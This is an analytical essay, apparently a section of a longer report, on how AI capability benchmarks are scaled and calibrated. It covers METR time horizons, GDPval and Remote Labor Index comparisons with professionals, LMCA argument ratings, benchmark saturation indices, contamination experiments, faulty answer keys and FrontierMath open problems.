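No scale described here has an agreed step size, so it is hard to say how much better one model is than another. METR measured a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In hours, that gain of about 7 is larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but it is a little over one doubling, compared with about 13 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5. Counting in doublings sounds much more sensible, but the measurements don't show which unit is right.

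Time also does not provide a natural zero for ability. Although zero seconds is a real zero for time, a system with no software ability would have no measurable time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, zero corresponds to one unit of time, so its position depends on the unit the evaluator chose.

Epoch's index gets its step size from the S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The curve's shape is an assumption, and a different shape could change the gaps between models without changing their order. The people who write the criteria for demand scales decide how far apart the levels are. Romero and colleagues' estimates showed that one level can be a much bigger step for people on one scale than on another.

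Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that METR's published horizons are already partly a model-based scale. They converted their estimates of each system's ability, α, into minutes with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the results were almost identical to METR's horizons, explaining 99.6% of the variation. Their own horizon estimates, which allow for the flat stretch, were further from METR's. METR's figures may therefore measure ability well even where they are wrong about the length of task a system can complete half the time.

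Human time is still much easier to understand than an index score. A manager can picture a four-hour task and ask whether it resembles the work of the company's own staff, but can't picture a score of 150. However, an index can combine dozens of tests and include models that nobody has run on METR's tasks. Converting the index to hours makes it easier to understand but brings back the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Demand scales are the most useful for explaining a particular failure, but only if the ratings are accurate.

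The choice of scale matters most for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index and a WeirdML index. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted each of them best, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

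The agreement between the first three is weaker evidence than it looks. They concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training, and some of the same FrontierMath results are used in both the mathematics index and Epoch's general index. The result also depends on taking the logarithm of METR's horizons. If the horizons are measured in minutes, even a constant doubling time looks like acceleration. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 on every one of these scales, but whether progress has doubled in speed depends on the scale.

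## Open-ended work scored against professionals

A marketing plan can be better or worse, but it has no single right answer. To set the difficulty of work like this, evaluation designers usually have professionals do the same job and compare the AI's work with theirs. How hard it is to match the professionals' work depends on who they were and how long they had.

Evaluation designers compare models with people in three main ways. They give both the same amount of time, ask judges to choose between two pieces of work without knowing who made them, or use existing results from contests and paid jobs.

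### The same amount of time

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, has seven environments. Each contains a machine learning problem, a working but poor solution, and a scorer that participants can run as often as they like.

| Problem | What the score depends on |
|---|---|
| Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model | Running time |
| Speed up a calculation on a graphics card | Running time |
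| Repair a language model whose internal word list has been scrambled | How well it predicts text |
| Build a language model without using division or exponentials | How well it predicts text |
| Use small experiments to choose the best design for a large model | Quality of the choice and accuracy of the prediction |
| Train GPT-2 to answer questions | How often its answers beat those of other GPT-2 versions |
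| Write a scaffold that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | Share of problems solved |

These scores are in different units, so METR puts them on a common scale. If s is a participant's score, s₀ is the score of the starting solution and s₁ is the score of a strong reference solution written by an expert, then

normalised score = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. For running times, METR takes logarithms first. If a script starts at 400 seconds and the reference solution takes 100, a participant who gets it down to 200 has made one of the two halvings needed to match the reference and scores 0.5. Someone who beats the reference solution scores above 1.

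METR recruited 61 experts, including graduate students and people from its professional network, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, two of the best models at the time.

| Total time per environment | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agent scored about four times as high as the experts |
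| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored about twice as high |

Whether the agents had reached expert level depended on how much time they and the people were given. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, which was a large advantage in the first two hours, when many people were still learning the code. After that, people gained more from extra time than the agents did.

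In the 32-hour result, the human score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, rather than one expert's work over most of a week. The agents' time was also split into shorter runs. Taking the best of several people's attempts raises the human score, so the result is better evidence of how agents compare with a small group of experts working separately than with a typical expert.

These results are for 2024 models, and models have improved rapidly since. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

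### Blind comparison with a professional's work

RE-Bench still relies on a program to compute scores. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses human judges instead. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, journalists and mechanical engineers. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, then picked the occupations in each that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer.

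Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. Each task has a request, often some files, and the professional's own finished product, such as a legal brief or a slide deck. The tasks took them about seven hours each, on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220.

To grade a model, OpenAI shows the model's work and the expert's to another professional in the same occupation, without saying which is which. The grader picks the better one or declares a tie. The figure usually reported is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at just under half, and GPT-5 reached about 40%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

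If ties count in the model's favour, 50% is a misleading threshold for equality with professionals. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the professionals, and graders declare a tie in a fifth of comparisons. The model will win 40% of comparisons and lose 40%, but its score will be 60%.

The win rate also ignores the size of each win or loss. If a model writes a slightly clearer contract than the lawyer in nine cases and leaves out the payment terms in the tenth, it scores 90%, but a law firm might reasonably prefer the lawyer.

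### Contests and paid jobs

Hiring professionals is expensive, so some designers use work that people have already done. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. An agent gets a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard.

The best agent in the original tests, o1-preview, earned at least a bronze medal in 17% of the contests with one attempt and in 34% with eight. It had 24 hours per attempt, while Kaggle contests often last for months.

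The level of skill a medal represents varies by contest. In a contest with fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% get at least a bronze, whereas in one with more than 1,000 teams only the top 10% do. The entrants differ too, since some contests attract beginners and others have large prizes. The agent also has an advantage on older leaderboards, because it can use methods invented after the contest and may have seen discussions of the winning solutions in training. OpenAI looked for signs that familiarity with a contest had raised GPT-4o's scores and found none.

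A contest that is still running avoids the problem of outdated methods. The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR (2026) used a constrained version to test Claude Mythos 5.1 in September.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses paid jobs instead. Its 240 projects came from freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the work they had delivered. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings and small video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average was about 29 hours and $630. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

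When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, although it had won or tied about 40% of its GDPval comparisons. Both tests compare the model with a paid professional, so "as good as a professional" isn't a single level of difficulty. The Remote Labor Index projects were longer, and many required video, audio or 3D design, which the agents handled badly. Some of the files the agents produced were empty or wouldn't open. GDPval has more of the documents, spreadsheets and slides that language models are good at. These results are more than a year old, and stronger models would probably do better on both tests, but the gap between the two is too large to be due to chance.

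### METR's judgment tasks

In one of the judgment tasks METR added in November, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. This kind of judgment matters for automating AI research because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running before anyone can measure how well they went.

According to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results could both be true if a design can meet the bar by being competent enough for a researcher to take seriously, even if METR wouldn't spend money to build it.

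METR (2026) had seen similar weaknesses in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A single observation on one task is only weak evidence of a general pattern.

In another November task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of expert-rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5.

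### How to score a philosophical argument

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes how Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues built LMCA to test reasoning about questions that have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one. For example, nobody can mark a model right or wrong on whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides of that debate can often agree on whether a particular objection is good or bad, especially if they know which text it responds to.

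Each item therefore consists of a short text that takes a position and a critique of it. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including:

- centrality, or how important the attacked point is to the position
- strength, or how well the attack on that point succeeds
- correctness, or whether the critique's claims are true
- clarity
- an overall rating

One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from the facts that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave ratings between 0.95 and 1 to another critique, which targets the second premise because it implies that people ought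 to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

Cooper and colleagues compared models by how they ordered pairs of critiques of the same position. A model gets no penalty for putting a pair in the same order as the experts. If it reverses the order, the penalty is the difference between the experts' ratings, so reversing two critiques that the experts rated 0.9 and 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.6. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.146 for GPT-4o. GPT-5, the best model tested, averaged 0.080, a little less than half the penalty for random ratings.

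The version that Epoch AI tracks is larger, with 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts don't fully agree with each other, LMCA's estimated ceiling is about 85 rather than 100, based on about 50 critiques that four to six people rated independently.

Given this ceiling, a model that scores 80 would be close to the best result anyone could expect, although it might look a fifth short of perfect. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few critiques. The ratings also reflect a narrower range of judgment than their total number suggests. At least half of the critiques were rated by only one person, and in the version that Cooper and colleagues describe, Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques. A model that disagrees with the ratings may therefore sometimes be disagreeing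 only with her.

### Whether open-ended tasks are harder for models

Models may be worse at work that no program can check, because developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can recognise success. Cooper and colleagues found some support for this. Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering greatly improves results in mathematics, but it made little difference to how well models judged critiques, and sometimes made their judgments worse. Their best guess is that models learned to reason on mathematics and code, and that the skill didn't carry over to philosophy. They tested models from 2025 and earlier, so this may have changed.

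According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks set by employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier and also easier to check. But if the employees' tasks are also harder for people, the difference doesn't show that models have a special weakness in open-ended work. To show that, an evaluator would need tasks of both kinds that people do equally well.

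GDPval is evidence against a general weakness of models at open-ended work. Its tasks have no answer key, and by March 2026 graders rated a model's work as good as or better than the professional's most of the time. The difficulty models have with open-ended work may therefore come more from particular features, such as choosing a research direction, than from the lack of a right answer.

The way people grade open-ended work can also make models look better or worse than they are.

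**Disagreement between graders** pulls results towards the middle. OpenAI reported that GDPval's graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Suppose there are no ties and each grader has the same chance, q, of choosing the product that is truly better. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives a q of about 82%. A model that is truly better on 80% of tasks would then win 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18, or 69%. A model that is truly better on only 20% of tasks would win 31%. Noisy grading flatters weak models and penalises strong ones, so it can't explain why a weak model loses most of its comparisons. In practice, graders probably disagree mainly about close cases, so the effect would be smaller when one side is much better.

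Experts can disagree more about parts of a judgment than about the whole. Four experts rated the strength of one LMCA critique of approval voting from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings were all between 0.27 and 0.35. Those who thought the critique stronger tended to think it less central. An evaluator who reported only the strength ratings would have greatly overstated how much the experts disagreed overall.

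Graders can mistake polish for quality. In OpenAI's analysis, Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was better at accuracy. Layout is part of a slide deck's quality, but a grader can judge it in seconds and may need an hour to find a wrong figure. Blind grading doesn't fully solve this, because graders can often guess who produced the work. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters but note that the ones written by language models were often obvious. They also warn that a model could do well on LMCA by recognising style, since the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

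Missing context usually puts the model at a disadvantage. The professional who wrote a GDPval task knew the client, the company and the purpose of the document, while the model has only the request and files. When OpenAI removed some of the context from GDPval requests, GPT-5 did worse. A professional from another company would presumably do worse too, so some of the original expert's apparent skill may be knowledge of the job. An unusually complete request creates the opposite problem, because the test then leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants.

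### Organisational difficulty

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks leave out much of what makes work in organisations hard. They distinguish technical difficulty, which remains even when a worker has a clear goal, the necessary information and the authority to act, from organisational difficulty, which arises when the worker has to get these from other people.

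In the main example, a human resources employee has to work out some staff members' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the relevant facts are divided between a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of the sources conflict, some are confidential, and there's a deadline, so it matters whom the employee asks first. Similarly, a nurse may find it easy to give a routine dose of medication but can't do so until a doctor has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it.

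Barres and colleagues list six sources of organisational difficulty: dependence on other tasks, divided knowledge, divided authority, timing, conflicting interests, and conditions that change during the work. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for claims of these in the papers describing 522 prominent benchmarks. They found such claims for only 118 benchmarks (23%), and about half of those had a claim for just one source. They found none for GDPval or the Remote Labor Index, since the agent works alone with the materials it needs.

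Benchmarks that include such conditions tend to simplify them. Of the 27 with divided authority, 11 represent it as a written policy that the agent must follow. Of the 66 with divided or conflicting information, only four include colleagues who hold some of it. Usually the agent gets documents that contradict each other, which tests careful reading more than knowing whom to ask.

Two of the four researchers work for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to create evaluations and training data for AI developers. Mercor could profit if developers decided they needed a new type of benchmark, which is a reason to check how the researchers counted. Their method gives some grounds for caution, because they classified benchmarks from the papers alone and would have missed any condition that a benchmark contains but its paper doesn't describe. They also found that organisational content is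 becoming more common. Of the prominent benchmarks, 33% of those from 2026 claimed some, compared with 1 of the 49 from before 2023. When they looked specifically at benchmarks that seemed organisational or were based on games, 77% claimed at least one of the six conditions, so such benchmarks exist but few are prominent.

I think the central claim accurately describes GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. A model that matches a professional on those tests has matched the part of the job that an outsider could do from a folder of files. However, the count doesn't show that models are worse than people at the rest of the job. Knowledge divided among people and slow approvals make work harder for humans too, and a new employee may struggle with them as much as an agent does.

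Barres and colleagues suggest keeping the technical task the same and varying the conditions around it. An evaluator could give people and agents two versions of the merger problem, one with every document in a single folder and one with the same facts spread among five simulated colleagues. If people's success rate fell from 90% to 75% and the agents' fell from 90% to 40%, the agents would have a specific weakness in organisational work. If both fell to 75%, the second version would simply be a harder task.

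τ²-bench (Barres et al.), a customer-service benchmark, compares agents that solve a problem alone with agents that have to guide a simulated user through the solution. Agents succeed substantially less often when they have to guide the user. But the user is a language model, and researchers don't yet know how well such simulations represent real people. Without results from people in the same two conditions, it is also unclear whether guiding someone else is harder for an agent than for a human support worker.

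## Saturation, when a test becomes too easy to tell models apart

A benchmark's tasks stay the same while models improve, so eventually the strongest models all score near the top. The benchmark is then saturated. A high score still shows that a model is strong, but not which of two strong models is better.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, in which a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are also close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but not near the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, five models that all score about 30% may be held back by a problem that a new training method will fix, after which the benchmark could separate them again.

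Saturation is different from human parity. If people average 80% on a large benchmark and three models score 82%, 88% and 94%, all three beat the human average, but the benchmark still tells them apart. Saturation is also different from mastery, which means reliably doing the kind of task the benchmark was meant to represent. Models might all score 97% on a benchmark of 200 short translations and still garble long contracts, which the benchmark didn't include.

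### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, SE, and convert the result to an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. The standard error depends on the number of questions, n:

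SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The researchers divide by √n, rather than by n as in the usual formula, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. If they divided by n, the largest benchmarks would almost never look saturated.

If the best model scores 94% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 90%, the standard error is 8.6 points, the gap is about half of that, and the index is 0.80. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or above high saturation and 0.9 or above very high. The usual formula would give a standard error of only 1.9 points and an index of 0.01, which counts as low. When the researchers tested how much this choice of formula matters, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting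 how many are saturated.

The index also leaves out the second condition, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the best of five models solved two of 68 unsolved mathematics problems and the others solved none. By my calculation the index is 0.78, so this benchmark would count as highly saturated even though every model failed at least 97% of the problems. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores, and their count of saturated benchmarks may include some on which scores have only stagnated.

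### Which benchmarks saturate

The researchers collected benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers and from widely cited papers, and kept 60 that use only text. They recorded 14 properties that might be related to saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation.

| Property | Relationship with saturation |
|---|---|
| Age | 43% of benchmarks up to two years old were saturated, and 55% of those over five years old |
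| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks were less saturated |
| Questions chosen or written by experts | Less saturated than other benchmarks of similar age |
| Private test questions | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers | No clear difference |
| Several languages | Less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Known quality problems | More saturated, but 21 months older on average |

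Akhtar and colleagues conclude that expert curation helps a benchmark last but keeping its test data private does not. They attribute the effect of a benchmark's age to developers repeatedly optimising models against it, but say their analysis can't identify the cause.

I think that caution is right, and it applies to most of the table. The trend with age was not statistically significant, and a few benchmarks could erase it. Even a strong trend would have several possible explanations, because with an older test, questions have had more time to leak, developers have had more time to practise, and models have had more time to improve in general. Today's models would probably saturate a 2019 reading test immediately, even if it had been kept secret since it was written.

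Larger tests do separate models better, but the formula for the index also guarantees part of the correlation between the index and test size. If the benchmark in the example above had 10,000 questions instead of 400, the same scores would give an index of 0.34 instead of 0.80.

The result on private questions is weak because the study has only four private benchmarks, or eight in another version of the paper. Even if privacy halved the rate of saturation from 48% to 24%, there would still be about a one in four chance that two or more of four private benchmarks were saturated, so these data don't rule out a large benefit. Privacy protects only against leaks, so it would make little difference if most saturation came from real improvement.

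Expert curation may delay saturation mainly because experts tend to write harder questions. A benchmark on which models start at 5% leaves more room for improvement than one on which they start at 60%. The regression did not include initial difficulty, so it can't separate the effect of expert curation from that of difficulty. Paying experts to write easy questions would probably do little to delay saturation.

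To find out whether publishing a test's questions makes scores rise faster, a designer could divide a pool of questions at random, publish one half, keep the other private, and test new models on both for two years. If scores rose faster on the published half, publication would be the likely cause.

### Three reasons for a high score

A model can score highly because it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, or because its developer trained it on the test questions or heavily on similar ones. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses "benchmaxxing" for an extreme case, in which developers pursue high scores while their models lag at the underlying skill.

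In principle, new tests can tell these explanations apart. Imagine a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about tax law.

| Reason for the high score | New multiple-choice questions | Real tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in tax law | Score stays high | Score stays high |
| Training aimed at the test format | Score stays high | Score falls |
| Training on the test questions | Score falls | Score falls |

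The reasons usually overlap. Practising for a test can teach a useful skill, and a model that can answer multiple-choice questions may fail to complete tax returns because they require extra skills. A fall in the last column is therefore weaker evidence than a fall in the middle one.

Some evidence suggests that rising scores reflect more than practice. Models have improved at Epoch AI's puzzles from a game it doesn't name, although developers are unlikely to have trained on that game. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which might mean that a general ability is improving. Epoch AI points out that this could also happen if developers obtain training data for each subject separately before every release.

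### Detecting contamination and measuring its effect

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. An evaluator with the training data can search it for the questions, for example by looking for long runs of identical words. *LeakScale* (2026), in a review of earlier research, explains that this often fails because training data is very large and outsiders usually can't get it. A search for identical text also misses translations and paraphrases, which can raise scores too.

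Without access to the training data, an evaluator has to look for signs in the model's behaviour that it has seen the test questions. The evaluator can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it completes the second half word for word, or compare its scores on questions published before and after the end of the training data. If a model scores 80% on a 2024 mathematics contest and 60% on the 2026 contest, it may have seen the earlier questions, or the later contest may have been harder. *LeakScale* adds that detection can become harder after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

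Contamination is easier to measure when researchers cause it themselves. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 ordinary examples, another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus all the questions from six benchmarks (repeated three times), and a third on 1.2 million ordinary examples. The table shows five of the benchmarks and the average for all six, which includes GPQA-Diamond.

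| Benchmark | 15,000 ordinary examples | 10,000 plus the test questions | 1.2 million ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 50.8% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Minerva Math | 34.0% | 44.5% | 37.5% |
| Average of six | 42.5% | 53.3% | 61.2% |

Contamination raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half the gain from 80 times as many ordinary training examples. The effect ranged from zero on AMC to 18 points on AIME 2025. The contaminated model still failed 60% of the AIME problems, although it had trained on each of them three times, so a mediocre score doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated.

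These figures come from deliberately contaminating a small model, so they don't measure how much contamination adds to a commercial model's score. That effect could be much smaller if the questions appeared once among trillions of words of training text. Still, the top two models on HLE-Diamond are only 8 points apart, so an effect as large as the small model's in one of them could reverse their order.

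Contamination can also be less direct, as when models train on the public software projects behind SWE-bench Verified without seeing the tasks in benchmark form. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly reflect this exposure, and that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions.

### How wrong answer keys cap the score

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that errors in MMLU prevent any model from scoring much above 93% without cheating. The true limit may be slightly higher, since a model can match a wrong answer key by luck and some errors don't affect the answer. OpenAI's models came close to this limit, rising from 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 to 90.2% with GPT-4.1 a year later, and AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. The limit was much lower for the original Humanity's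 Last Exam and the first version of FrontierMath, where a larger share of questions had errors.

Near the maximum score, the worse model can get the higher score. If 50 of a test's 1,000 questions have the wrong official answer, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that gets some of those 50 wrong in the same way as the answer key can score higher.

- Model A answers every question correctly. It gets credit for the 950 sound questions and scores 95%.
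- Model B answers 940 of the sound questions correctly. On 30 of the faulty ones it gives the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because it has seen the key or shares a common misconception. It scores 97%.

Model B really answered at most 960 questions correctly, but it scores two points higher. A standard significance test would not reveal the problem, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so Model B's lead would count as statistically significant.

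More generally, if e is the share of faulty keys, a is a model's accuracy on the sound questions and m is how often it matches the faulty keys, then

score = (1 − e)a + em

If 5% of a test's questions are faulty, a score of 95% is compatible with an accuracy of 94.7% to 100% on the sound questions, and a score of 97% with an accuracy of 96.8% to 100%. The second range lies entirely within the first. Adding more questions of the same quality wouldn't narrow these ranges, because the share of faulty questions would stay the same.

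Correcting the answer keys helps, but experts have to do it. Suspicious questions can be found easily by looking for those where strong models agree with each other but not with the key. However, this misses the errors that models share with the key, which are the ones that inflate scores.

### Harder tasks, new questions and stricter scoring

The most obvious remedy is to make harder tests. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes classic benchmarks as text-only questions that are quick to do, easy to grade, and answered better by human experts than by models. The post suggests relaxing one of these requirements, for example by adding images or making the tasks longer, but warns that such benchmarks take more time and money to create.

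Long tasks are especially expensive to test on people. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. In METR's original data, people failed about half of the longer tasks. At that rate, getting three successful timings would take about six attempts and cost $48,000, and a set of 20 such tasks would cost almost $1 million. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for a month.

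Designers can also replace questions regularly, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend. This limits contamination, but every new batch has to be checked. If designers replace 100 questions every three months and pay three experts $100 each per question to try them, the human baseline alone costs $120,000 a year. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which would make models appear to get worse or better. Designers can correct for this by keeping some old questions in every version, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

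Adding questions of the same difficulty is a slow way to regain precision. A designer needs about 2,700 questions to separate a model with a true accuracy of 96% from one at 97%, if the expected gap is to be twice its standard error.

Stricter scoring makes existing tasks more useful for comparing models. Humanity's First Exam separates the top models much more clearly when they have to answer all 16 related prompts correctly. The main drawback is that each model has to be run many times. Stricter scoring also magnifies errors in the test. If 1% of the prompts have wrong reference answers and related prompts are grouped in families of four, almost 4% of the families become practically impossible for an accurate model. A reliability score is also weak evidence of whether a model could do something harder.

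### Unsolved problems as test items

Designers can delay saturation by using problems that nobody has solved. FrontierMath: Open Problems began in 2026 with 14 problems from professional mathematicians, and Epoch AI expanded it to 50 in July. Each problem comes with a program that can check a proposed solution, even though no solution was known when the problem was added. For example, one problem asked for a polynomial with a certain kind of symmetry, which is hard to find but quick to check.

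This requirement excludes much of mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the problems mostly ask for concrete objects or algorithms, and that AI may be unusually good at these. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved, because the desired object doesn't exist or is too large to check. If 30% of the 50 problems are impossible, a perfect mathematician could solve only 35. As with wrong answer keys, the maximum score is below 100%, but here nobody knows what it is.

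Epoch AI retires a problem from the benchmark once anyone solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It doesn't report a percentage score for each model. The benchmark can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but it isn't designed to rank models.

Maintaining the problem set takes continuing work. According to the change log on its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI has removed two problems whose verifiers couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough, and another that proved less notable than expected. Deciding who solved a problem can also be difficult. When a team found the polynomial in August, Epoch AI credited the human mathematicians, although one of them said it was practically impossible to draw a sharp line between their reasoning and the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a category for problems that people and AI solve together.

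FrontierMath Erdős produces scores because it gives every model the same 68 problems, with one attempt at each and a budget of $300 per attempt. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems from more than 600 unsolved ones posed by Paul Erdős. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets. The model solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for its original run on the benchmark. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and two others in only one of three attempts. A score of 3% therefore measures what the model did under a particular budget, not the most it can do.

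To prevent contamination, Epoch AI can later exclude any problem that someone solved before a model's training data cutoff, and compare models on the rest. This works only while enough problems remain unsolved.

OpenAI ran a much larger test in October 2026. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The results solve open problems or make substantial progress on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt.

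If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made at least partial progress on about 9% of them. Reporting the number of problems attempted makes the result much more informative. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August, costing less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. The 9% isn't comparable with the 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, because OpenAI chose its own problems and counted partial progress, whereas Epoch AI counted only complete proofs in Lean.

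### Difficulty that nobody can measure with people

An unsolved problem has no human baseline in the usual sense. Its human pass rate is zero by definition, whether the problem is slightly beyond the best mathematicians, far beyond them, or impossible. The only evidence of how hard it is for people is that they have tried and failed to solve it.

Failed attempts are stronger evidence that a problem is hard when more people have tried to solve it and have tried harder. Many of Erdős's problems stayed open only because few mathematicians had paid attention to them, and they eventually proved easy. In the first version of FrontierMath: Open Problems, the estimated number of mathematicians who had made a serious attempt ranged from 2–4 for some problems to 50–100 for others. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, three failures would be compatible with a chance as high as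 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After 75 failures, the upper limit would be about 4%. But mathematicians often try the same methods, so 75 failures may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones.

Epoch AI also asked contributors how long the most suitable mathematician would need for a 50% chance of solving each problem. The answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. According to the launch announcement on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, the mathematicians stressed that these guesses were quite possibly "no better than noise", but Epoch AI thinks such a wide range contains some information. METR times people on its shorter tasks, but nobody can check these guesses that way.

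### Calibrating a test while models improve

Designers who want a human baseline have to find suitable people, wait for them to finish, and then check the results, while models keep improving. This might take six months, in which time a model horizon of 12 hours would grow to 31 hours at METR's earlier doubling time of 131 days. Tasks chosen to match the models at the start would be too short by the end.

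The cost also grows. At $50 an hour, one attempt at a 12-hour task costs $600. After two years at the same rate of progress, the horizon would be about 570 hours, and one attempt at a task that long would cost over $28,000. Raising models' scores is expensive too, but Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to do that than of how to make meaningful new benchmarks.

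Designers could respond by aiming well above current models. Judging by METR's curve, they would lose little information. If the curve's slope is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon would pass about 17% of 160-hour tasks. Assuming the curve holds at that length, each of those tasks would still provide more than half as much information as a 12-hour one. The horizon would take about 16 months to reach 160 hours. Much longer tasks could therefore be useful immediately and stay useful for over a year, if the designer can pay $8,000 for each human attempt.

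## Whether a score at human level shows human-level ability

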